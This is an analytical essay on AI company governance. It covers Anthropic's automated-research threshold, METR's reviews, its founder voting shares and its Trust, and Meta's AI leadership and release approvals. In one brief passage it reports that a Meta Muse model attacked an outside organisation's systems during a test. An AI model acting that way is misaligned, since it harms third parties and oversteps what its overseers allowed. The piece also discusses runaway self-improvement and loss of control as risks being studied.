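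1. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the previous rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.
2. It must be plausible that automated research is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
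3. The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

A company could double its researchers' productivity without coming close to the threshold of doubling the rate of progress. Suppose it normally triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. To double that rate, it would have to fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

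On 10 February 2026, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force. It admitted that the judgement was becoming harder to make with confidence and was "more subjective than we would like". In May, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that Anthropic's first risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026).

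Anthropic also revised the definition twice before its next report. In April it specified that the doubling referred to AI capabilities as a whole, not to researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI assistance only offset a slowdown elsewhere, so that overall progress stayed constant or slowed. Both changes fit the stated purpose of detecting the start of runaway self-improvement, but they made the threshold harder to reach. The second took effect one week before 15 July, the date of the models covered by the next report. Anthropic disclosed it in a section on the updated threshold near the beginning of its *Risk Report* (2026).

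### The August estimate

Anthropic published that 186-page report on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company disclosed that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code it added to its products and systems. It said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the report, judged Anthropic less confident in that rating than before, because the models had become too good for the company's best task-based tests to measure further improvement.

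Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR received. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate was just below two, and that it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

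The difference of 0.03 matters because the policy sets a threshold at two. The public wording put Anthropic below that threshold, while the private wording left open the possibility that it had already crossed it. Still, the same report disclosed unwelcome news that the company could have withheld, such as an 11-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credited the company with volunteering alarming information but found its definitions and some of its practices inadequate.

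### METR's reviews

Anthropic controlled much of what METR could publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in their October review of another part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company could have vetoed their work entirely. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. They had agreed to those terms before Amodei announced in September that outside evaluators would have permanent access to the company's safety practices, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026).

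METR investigated automated research in much more depth. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff received test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training, and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. They did not try the unreleased models. They could reach their own conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and remove confidential information from the published work.

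Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One of their main measures, a composite of many benchmarks, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

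In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that, on her reading of her colleagues' findings and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

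Readers cannot fully check either judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, but the redactions mean that the public must rely on METR's word when METR disagrees with Anthropic.

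McCandlish accepted part of this criticism. He wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". According to Brinsa, he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify but defended them on commercial and safety grounds.

### The November decision

On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The definition allowed this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. This also let Anthropic change its position without conceding that it had been wrong about its models in August.

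METR probably contributed to the change, since the announcement came five days after METR published its findings. But Anthropic had already described a factor above two as plausible in its private August report, and newer models had appeared since. Amodei had been calling for slower AI development since September, and the planned share sale also gave the company a legal reason for caution.

Anthropic presented each of these judgements as the company's own. Under the policy, Amodei and the officer had to approve the August report and send it to the board and the Trust. Kaplan became the officer in October 2024 and McCandlish held the post in November 2026, so either could have approved the report as officer. McCandlish's comments on METR's work suggest that he supported the November announcement, but they do not establish whether he persuaded Amodei or the two had agreed all along.

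Meeting the threshold did not automatically require Anthropic to stop anything. If a model counts as highly capable, the company must get an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report on it, and the commitments about competitors apply. But Anthropic based its November decision on future models, so it could argue that none of its existing models counts. The commitments about competitors also allowed it to continue if a competitor was close behind with weaker safeguards.

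Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Amodei announced the pause on 30 November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). He wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on its developers being willing, or required, to withhold it if they see signs of trouble.

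The pause is good evidence that Anthropic was still willing to hold models back after it removed its promise to do so. But the pause applies only to general release, while the old promise also covered training. The policy also sets no conditions for ending a voluntary pause, so Amodei and McCandlish could presumably end this one by approving the next release.

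## Anthropic's seven co-founders and their majority vote

Seven co-founders control Anthropic's shareholder vote: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, also decide together on risk reports. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the seven have jointly directed one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. They can outvote all other shareholders combined, but they cannot dismiss the chief executive, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the board's seven directors.

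### Leaving OpenAI to start a competitor

The founders had much less formal authority at OpenAI. Dario Amodei was its vice-president of research, Daniela Amodei was vice-president of safety and policy, Clark was policy director, and Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3. None of them sat on the board. They began leaving with several colleagues in late 2020 because they disagreed with the company's direction, and founded Anthropic in January 2021.

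The departures did not visibly change OpenAI's course. It released ChatGPT less than two years later and became a large consumer business, without some of the people best placed to argue for more caution. The founders later gained influence over OpenAI because Anthropic became a possible merger partner in 2023 and an alternative employer for OpenAI's unhappy researchers. But they had also added a competitor to an industry that Dario Amodei would later ask to slow down.

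### Five classes of shares

For more than five years, Anthropic's founders had no special votes and owned little of the company by the standards of technology founders. Dario Amodei held roughly 2%, according to The Information, and the other six had similar stakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* called his stake one of the smallest for a founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades. If votes had been proportional to ownership, the seven together would have had about 14%.

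In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic was planning to give its founders extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The following month, Anthropic was asking its existing shareholders to approve joint control by the seven founders. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compared the plan to Palantir's arrangement, in which the data-analysis company's three founders share control through a special class of stock.

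Anthropic described the final design in the S-1 it filed on 26 October. The company has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
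| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | The Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |

Anthropic amended the filing in November and issued the final prospectus on the 18th. Its Class A shares began trading the next day under the symbol ANT, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the final prospectus kept both the founders' 50.1% and the Trust's board majority. Investors paid $83 a share, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a simultaneous private share sale.

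Class N shares carry no votes, which matters because some of Anthropic's largest owners are also its suppliers. Zinner reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, all of it in Class N. In the private sale, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies also bought only Class N shares. A supplier that wanted Anthropic to buy more chips or release models faster therefore could not use these shares to vote for that. It could still have influence through its contracts, which govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner adds that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

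### Four founders can decide a vote

The number of votes attached to the Class F share changes so that it always equals 50.1% of the total. If all the other shares carry 1,000 million votes, those votes make up the remaining 49.9%, so the total is 1,000 million divided by 0.499, or about 2,004 million. The Class F share therefore carries about 1,004 million votes.

Other shareholders cannot overcome the Class F share's margin of four million votes, because its votes increase with theirs. If Anthropic issued enough new Class A shares to double the other votes to 2,000 million, the Class F share would carry about 2,008 million. The founders' percentage of the votes cast also rises when other shareholders do not vote. If the others cast only 700 million of their 1,000 million votes, the Class F share accounts for about 59% of the votes cast. Any Class A shares that the founders own personally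 give them additional votes.

The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so four of them can settle any general shareholder vote. Together, those four own roughly 8% of the company, at about 2% each. Dario Amodei has one vote, the same as Olah or Brown, so the other founders can outvote him. He and his sister need two more founders for a majority.

Amodei has less personal control over Anthropic than Mark Zuckerberg has over Meta, one of the companies whose share structures Lichtenberg compared with Anthropic's. Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes and can decide alone, while Amodei needs the support of at least three co-founders. They all report to him, directly or through someone else, which may make them reluctant to vote against him, but they are also very hard to replace and hold stakes about as large as his.

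If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If Class A shareholders favour it by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes split the same way and the proposal passes. Class A shareholders therefore decide the outcome only when the founders lack a majority. This gives the founders a reason to settle disagreements privately, so outsiders may never learn of them.

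### Why they cannot dismiss the chief executive

The chief executive answers to the board, not directly to the shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, listed the directors in early October, before the share sale. The table combines that list with the new voting rules.

| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now | Directors in October 2026 |
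|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Common shareholders | All voting shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| One | Investors with preferred shares | All voting shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% | Yasmin Razavi |
| Four | The Trust | The Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

The listing therefore shifted power from investors, who had previously chosen one director themselves, to the founders, but it did not give the founders a majority of the board.

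If the other six founders wanted to remove Dario Amodei as chief executive, they could use the Class F share to take away his board seat and fill all three general seats with people who agreed with them. They would still need the support of at least one of the four directors elected by the Trust, because three directors cannot outvote four. The Trust's four directors could dismiss Amodei even if all seven founders objected.

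The directors would also have to consider how the founders might respond. OpenAI's board had the votes to dismiss Altman in 2023 but reinstated him after hundreds of employees threatened to follow him. Anthropic's founders run much of the company, and its staff could make the same threat. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalled that episode in asking who can say no when the company's commercial interests conflict with its mission. The Trust clearly has the legal power to do so through its directors, but a legal majority did not enable OpenAI's board to keep Altman out.

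The vacancy in October could also have mattered, because Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan made up only half of the six sitting directors and the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. Amodei could therefore have decided a three-to-three vote on an ordinary question, though it is much less certain that he could have broken a tie over his own dismissal. An empty seat can still deprive the Trust of its working majority without changing its legal rights. After the listing, one of the Trust's four seats needed an additional approval, according to Zinner, which could make it slower to fill than the others.

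### When a founder leaves

The filing calls the founders who can vote "Continuing Founders", which implies that a founder can lose that status. Accounts of the filing do not make clear whether a founder dismissed from their job would lose it, or who would judge whether the board had good cause. If dismissal ended a founder's vote, the Trust's directors could change the membership of the Founder LLC by firing founders. If it did not, a chief executive the board had just dismissed could still help elect three of its members.

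Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that each of the seven can name successors in a confidential, ranked list. The ranking provides a replacement if the first choice is unavailable. Confidentiality may protect the people named from lobbying, but it also keeps investors from knowing who might inherit part of the majority vote. Anthropic justifies the founders' control by their knowledge of AI and their standing with employees, but a successor need not have either.

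KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, reported that once most of the co-founders have gone and the Class F share has ended, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups of similar size. Each group will serve a three-year term, so shareholders will vote on only two or three seats at a time. Many companies once used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer usually has to win two annual elections to gain a majority.

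While the Trust still elects four directors, it can prevent such a takeover by itself. The staggered elections would matter more if the Trust also lost its special share, a possibility Anthropic planned for in the filing. Even then, directors would have to follow rules protecting the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic said these provisions were meant to preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The provisions would also limit ordinary shareholders just as they gained a majority of the votes.

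### What the Trust controls

The Trust's main power is to elect and remove its four directors. According to Popular AI, the S-1 denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, so they cannot order Anthropic to change a model. But Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust could stop company decisions. Both accounts can be true if the Trust acts through its directors or through the few approval rights that the safety policy gives it.

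The Trust has places for five trustees, four of which were occupied when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. If they choose directors by the same majority, three people can decide who fills most of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they have less reason than the founders to care about its share price.

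The Trust has repeatedly been short of members. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* complained that the trustees had not replaced two colleagues who left in December and April, or filled an empty board seat. The Information reported that the Trust fell to three members in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an executive at Anthropic. A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to antagonise the people who could offer it, though Cuéllar's move does not show that he had been too friendly to management.

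The Trust first gained a majority of the board in April 2026, when it elected Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked in an online discussion whether the Trust had really elected a majority, as Anthropic had promised, and answered, "Kinda." By October, because of the vacancy, the directors elected by the Trust were only half of those in office.

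Critics have long doubted whether the Trust could survive a serious conflict with shareholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust under conditions that Anthropic had not published. Before the S-1 appeared, Fortune (2026) reported that the law professor Jesse Fried was concerned that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. In October, loops examined a version of the charter that did not let other shareholders override the Trust and required the Trust's consent to convert its Class T share into an ordinary one. He presumed that the power to dissolve the Trust was in the trust agreement, which is not public.

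The new structure seems to give part of this power to people inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The founders would use their Class F majority, and the employees their Class E shares, which Anthropic created for a few specified questions. The founders therefore cannot remove this check alone, but the employees whose votes they need work for them.

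How much protection the employee vote provides depends on the dispute. If the founders wanted to weaken the Trust to release a dangerous model, safety-minded employees might vote against them. If the Trust's directors had just dismissed a popular chief executive, the staff might side with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman. Employees also own Anthropic stock, so they might oppose the Trust if its decisions threatened the share price. The Class E vote is still more orderly than a threat to resign, and the directors would know in advance that they had to persuade the staff.

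### Daniela Amodei as president and chair

Daniela Amodei has one vote among the directors and one in the Founder LLC, so she cannot decide alone whether her brother stays as chief executive. But as chair, she has informal influence over which concerns directors discuss and when, because chairs usually help set a board's agenda and manage its discussions.

She also sits on the nominating and governance committee, which helps choose directors. Nasdaq usually requires companies to fill this committee with independent directors, which would exclude her as a manager. It exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single shareholder or group elects most of the board, and KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power. The Trust's control of the board therefore allows a manager to join the committee, even though the Trust exists partly to check management.

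The trustees must notify the same committee before they appoint a new trustee, so Daniela Amodei can learn in advance who may soon help choose the directors who supervise her. This notice could help catch a conflict of interest or an unsuitable candidate. It also gives management time to object privately before the appointment becomes public, though it does not give management a veto.

Three directors appointed by the Trust provide some counterweight to Anthropic's co-founders. Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director, a role that companies often create when the chair is also a manager. Narasimhan and Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. But all three have less daily contact with the business than Daniela Amodei, so they depend on executives for much of their information about it.

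As the chief executive's sister, the chair may protect him from criticism, or she may be the one person whose criticism he accepts. No public record of a disagreement between them shows which is closer to the truth.

### Pay and the missing co-founder

Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million for 2025, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article. Anthropic has a policy of paying its founders equally, and their holdings are almost equal. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, valued those holdings at about $200 billion, or nearly $29 billion each.

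Equal treatment of the founders probably makes the other six more independent of Dario Amodei. It leaves him less room to reward loyalty with pay, and a raise would matter little to people with $29 billion each. The same holdings give all seven a strong financial interest in Anthropic's success, even though the structure protects them from pressure by other shareholders. A 1% fall in the value of the shares would cost each founder about $290 million, roughly 16 times Amodei's pay for 2025.

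Ben Mann is not one of the seven, although Anthropic has often called him a co-founder. He helped develop GPT-3 at OpenAI, joined Anthropic at its founding and now co-leads Labs, its experimental products team. In a footnote on page 248 of the S-1, the company acknowledged that people often refer to him as a co-founder but said he would not take part in voting the Class F share.

Before the filing, Anthropic was inconsistent about whom it called a co-founder. Dina, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that Dario Amodei spoke of seven co-founders in 2024 and that a company video that December featured seven. But on 14 October 2026, 12 days before the filing, Anthropic called Mann a co-founder when it opened its Singapore office. A spokesperson told the Standard that Mann's role had not changed and that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

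Neither statement explains why Anthropic left Mann out. He and Olah have both been with Anthropic since it began, but Olah has one of the seven co-founder votes and Mann has none. The filing's other references to co-founders do not include Mann, so he may qualify for the Class E shares that go to ordinary employees.

### Protecting the mission or the founders

Anthropic argued in the filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Investors who bought shares at $83 may want quick growth, while the company's stated purpose can require it to delay a profitable product. Without special votes, the seven founders would have had little protection from shareholders who disagreed with such a delay. Nobody can outvote them on general matters, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

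Eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced the pause in the general release of new advanced models. The structure is meant to make such decisions easier, but the Class F share should not be credited with this one. Executives can delay a release without a shareholder vote, the Trust already elected most of the directors, and public benefit corporation law gives the board wide discretion. The share mainly adds protection against slower forms of pressure, such as campaigns to replace the three remaining directors, hostile shareholder proposals or a takeover bid that needs shareholders' approval.

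The founders' control also protects the mission only if they are willing to make sacrifices for it. Mowshowitz thought that in its S-1 Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The pause a month later is some evidence against the second criticism, although Anthropic had good reasons to reassure investors before the sale, and those reasons no longer applied afterwards.

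Critics of the structure worry about entrenchment, in which leaders keep power whether or not they use it well. Four people who own perhaps 8% of Anthropic can decide a general vote against holders of nearly all the rest, and they can pass their places to successors whose names are secret. The usual defence of founder control is that founders lose money when they make mistakes. That gives Anthropic's founders a reason to run the business well, but it does less to protect the public, which would bear most of the harm from a dangerous model.

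Another objection is that the founders supervise themselves. All seven have worked as managers or researchers at the company, and two have served as Responsible Scaling Officer. When shareholders vote on a complaint about how the founders have managed Anthropic, the founders cast the deciding votes. The main remedy is the Trust's directors, who, unlike ordinary shareholders, can question and dismiss executives.

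The case for the structure therefore rests largely on the Trust. Mowshowitz said it looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and the backgrounds of the people involved partly support this. The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is a leader in global health, and its three directors in October came from entertainment, medicine and government. They may be very good at noticing poor management or misleading accounts, but they are less likely to find a flaw in a technical argument that a model is safe, and the founders who would make that argument include some of the field's best-known researchers.

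## Meta: a chief scientist and a new chief AI officer

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has alone the kind of voting control that seven founders share at Anthropic. He owns 13% of the company but controls 61% of its votes, according to Fortune. So he can choose the directors who could dismiss him. Meta's other executives have whatever authority he delegates to them, and he can take it back.

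The titles of Meta's chief AI scientist and chief AI officer reveal little about how much Mark Zuckerberg has delegated to them. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in AI, was chief AI scientist while Meta spent heavily on a technology he considered a dead end. Alexandr Wang was a 28-year-old entrepreneur when Zuckerberg made him chief AI officer in June 2025, but he took charge of the teams that train Meta's models and gained a formal say over the models' release.

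### What the chief AI scientist controlled

LeCun founded the company's research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013 and stopped managing it day to day in 2018, when he became chief AI scientist. Meta gave him unusual freedom to do research without immediate pressure to develop a profitable product, according to *Zuckerberg’s Former Top AI Researcher Goes Scorched Earth on Meta* (2026). LeCun told the Financial Times that "money was clearly not going to be a problem".

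This freedom covered long-term research, but other executives controlled the products. A separate group, GenAI, developed the later versions of Llama, Meta's main family of language models. LeCun reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, according to Fortune (2025). Objecting to the product strategy would therefore have meant disagreeing with his own manager, who was partly responsible for it.

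LeCun argued publicly that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, would not lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Meta kept building them. LeCun also supported open release, and for years company policy matched his view. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model on their own computers.

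Zuckerberg had his own reasons for releasing Meta's models openly, so the match between the policy and LeCun's views does not show that Meta was taking LeCun's advice. In an open letter in July 2024, Zuckerberg argued that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away would not undercut its business. He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system. LeCun may have helped persuade him, and LeCun's reputation probably made the policy more credible to researchers. But when the two men disagreed about language models, Meta followed Zuckerberg.

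### How Zuckerberg rebuilt the AI teams

Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, fell short of expectations and lagged behind models from OpenAI and Google. Zuckerberg began asking people for advice, including Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports what the two men later said on a podcast about their first conversations. They spoke for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Zuckerberg remembered its first point as "you don't need a lot of people", because talent matters more than numbers. He said he was prepared to rebuild the team and needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave other companies.

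Zuckerberg pushed the deal through in five or six weeks, according to Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), a Chinese version of an interview with Wang. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing Scale at about $29 billion, and Wang joined Meta. In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) described the investment as a way to hire Wang and the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation team.

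On 30 June Zuckerberg announced that all of Meta's AI teams would join a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which would report directly to him. McKay, in *Meta Goes All-In on ‘Superintelligence’ with Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang*, reported that Wang would lead it and that Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, would co-lead products and applied research. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, described the overhaul as Zuckerberg's own gamble.

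In July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped create ChatGPT, as the division's chief scientist. Zhao was to set its research agenda, working directly with Zuckerberg and Wang. LeCun also remained a chief scientist, but only Zhao's job covered the models Meta was relying on. LeCun began reporting to Wang instead of Cox. In August Meta split the division into four teams. Wang led TBD Lab, which developed the main language models, and FAIR became one of the other three, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

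Wang has unusually direct authority over staff. More than 200 researchers report directly to him, according to Huxiu. This probably lets him move people between projects quickly, although nobody can supervise 200 people closely. He described his style as more like coaching than the hands-on management he practised at Scale.

Wang has less control over how much computing power Meta buys. The company expected capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025, and only Zuckerberg and the board could commit such sums. Wang was still answerable for the results. At an executive gathering in late 2025, Witman reported, the finance chief, Susan Li, repeatedly took him aside to warn that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

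### LeCun's account of his departure

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. He founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs to develop an alternative to large language models, and gave the Financial Times a blunt account of his last year at Meta. He said the Llama 4 team had used different versions of the model for different tests, so the published results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Briefly's *Yann LeCun calls Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'* quotes LeCun as saying that Zuckerberg then "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this". LeCun also claimed that Zuckerberg had sidelined the whole GenAI group, according to Small (2026) in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*.

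LeCun thought Wang learned fast but had "no experience with research or how you practice research" (Ngo, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*). He also said that Wang, although formally his manager, had not directed his work. LeCun's reputation evidently protected his research from the new reporting line, but it gave him no more say over Meta's models than before.

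Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led GenAI at Meta, had earlier said that outsiders could not reproduce Llama 4's results because cloud providers ran the model differently, according to Particle News' *Yann LeCun says Meta fudged Llama 4 benchmarks*. That could explain some of the discrepancies, but it does not address the charge that Meta tested several versions. Zuckerberg said only that the company was "not happy with the trajectory that we were on with Llama 4". Meta described the changes since then as a "ground-up overhaul" in its announcement of *Muse Wonder* (2026).

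LeCun had reasons to be harsh. He had lost an argument about strategy and was starting a company whose success depends on his being right about language models. His admission about the tests would be stronger evidence if he had led the team that ran them. But he and Zuckerberg, who had opposite interests in telling the story, agreed on the main point, which is that after Llama 4 Zuckerberg was unhappy with the people he had and decided to replace or bypass them.

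LeCun's departure does not seem to have changed Meta's plans. The company released its next large language model five months later. In June 2026 it appointed the computer scientist Dawn Song as vice-president of AI research. She said the next frontier was AI agents that are "economically valuable" (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). That goal is much closer to Meta's commercial plans than LeCun's research was.

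### Which executives can approve a release

Meta published a new version of its safety framework on 8 April 2026, the day it released Muse Spark, its first model since hiring Wang. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company called it "significantly updated and more rigorous". The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. It assigns most decisions to the chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk who reports to that officer.

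| Matter | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Rating a model's danger before Meta adds safeguards | The chief AI officer and the director |
| Approving a release, or asking for more tests or safeguards | Either of them, although another passage requires the officer's approval |
| Providing money, staff and computing power for risk work | The chief AI officer |
| Preparing safety reports and updates to the framework | The director, under the officer's supervision |
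| Receiving employees' reports of breaches | An internal governance team, the officer and the director |

The two passages about approving a release are hard to reconcile. One apparently lets the director approve a model alone, while the other also requires the chief AI officer's consent. Either way, the rules seem to let the chief AI officer release a model over the director's objection. If a model's risk is rated "High" or "Critical", Meta must first reduce it to a moderate level, but the same two people oversee the judgement that it has done so.

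Wang therefore builds the models and has the main say over whether they are safe to release. Meta's framework requires no approval above his, whereas those at OpenAI and Anthropic give the chief executive a part in the decision. Meta's board has only general oversight of compliance. An employee who thought Wang had approved a dangerous model could report it anonymously, but the report would go to Wang as well as the governance team.

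The approval rules do not mention Zuckerberg, but they do not stop him from telling Wang to release a model or hold it back. Outsiders still treat him as responsible. In August 2026, after Meta disclosed that a Muse model had attacked an outside organisation's systems during a test, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) addressed her questions about the company's governance to him.

Meta judged Muse Spark's remaining risks acceptable in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. By October it was referring to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" instead, so the approval rules may have changed since April.

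### The Muse models and their weights

In Wang's account, his colleagues played a large part in choosing to build the Muse personal agent, which carries out everyday tasks for its users. According to Huxiu, Friedman was among the first people in the division to try OpenClaw, an earlier personal agent, at the start of 2026. He gave it so much access to his life that it used his cameras to check whether he was drinking enough water. His enthusiasm persuaded Wang to try it too, and they argued for personal agents in a memo to the board. In February a team built a prototype within two weeks, then spent seven months making it reliable.

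Zuckerberg had chosen the broader goal in mid-2025, when he wrote a memo on "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Wang said that he, Friedman and others had helped write it. Wang had an interest in emphasising his own team's contribution, but his account of who recognised the potential of agents is more believable because he gave Friedman much of the credit.

Meta's policy on weights changed at about the same time. The Decoder reported that Zuckerberg signalled in a July 2025 paper on superintelligence that the company might not release its most advanced models. LeCun was still chief AI scientist then. Meta later kept the weights of Muse Spark private, which *Life After Llama* called a pivot away from the company's open-weights strategy. Meta did the same with the more capable Muse Wonder in October 2026.

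Meta still released some models openly. In August 2026 it published the weights of Glimmer, a much smaller model, under a licence that allows almost any use. Three days after announcing Muse Wonder, it released Muse Spark Open under a licence that limits some commercial uses (*Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Meta published detailed safety results immediately but said only that the full evaluation report would come "soon". A company cannot take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so any problem that outsiders found in the full report would be found too late to stop the release.

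*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons for generally keeping the most advanced models closed. Meta also has a commercial reason, because it now charges developers and subscribers for Muse Wonder. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that Meta did not sell access to models therefore no longer applies. Wang told reporters that he expected open-source AI to dominate the industry, so he is not opposed to open release in general. Zuckerberg suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. If the two men disagreed about Muse Wonder, Zuckerberg had the power to release it openly but did not.

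### Whether Wang changed the strategy

Within about a year of Wang's arrival, Meta had rebuilt its research teams, closed its best models and committed itself to personal agents, so it is easy to credit him with the new strategy. A Wall Street Journal profile in the Israeli newspaper Globes credited him with returning Meta to the AI race, though it also reported resentment among employees. Zuckerberg also relied on Wang's judgement. He recalled asking him, when they discussed spending $100 billion or $200 billion, "Alex, you sure this is going to work?" A discouraging answer might have led Zuckerberg to spend less.

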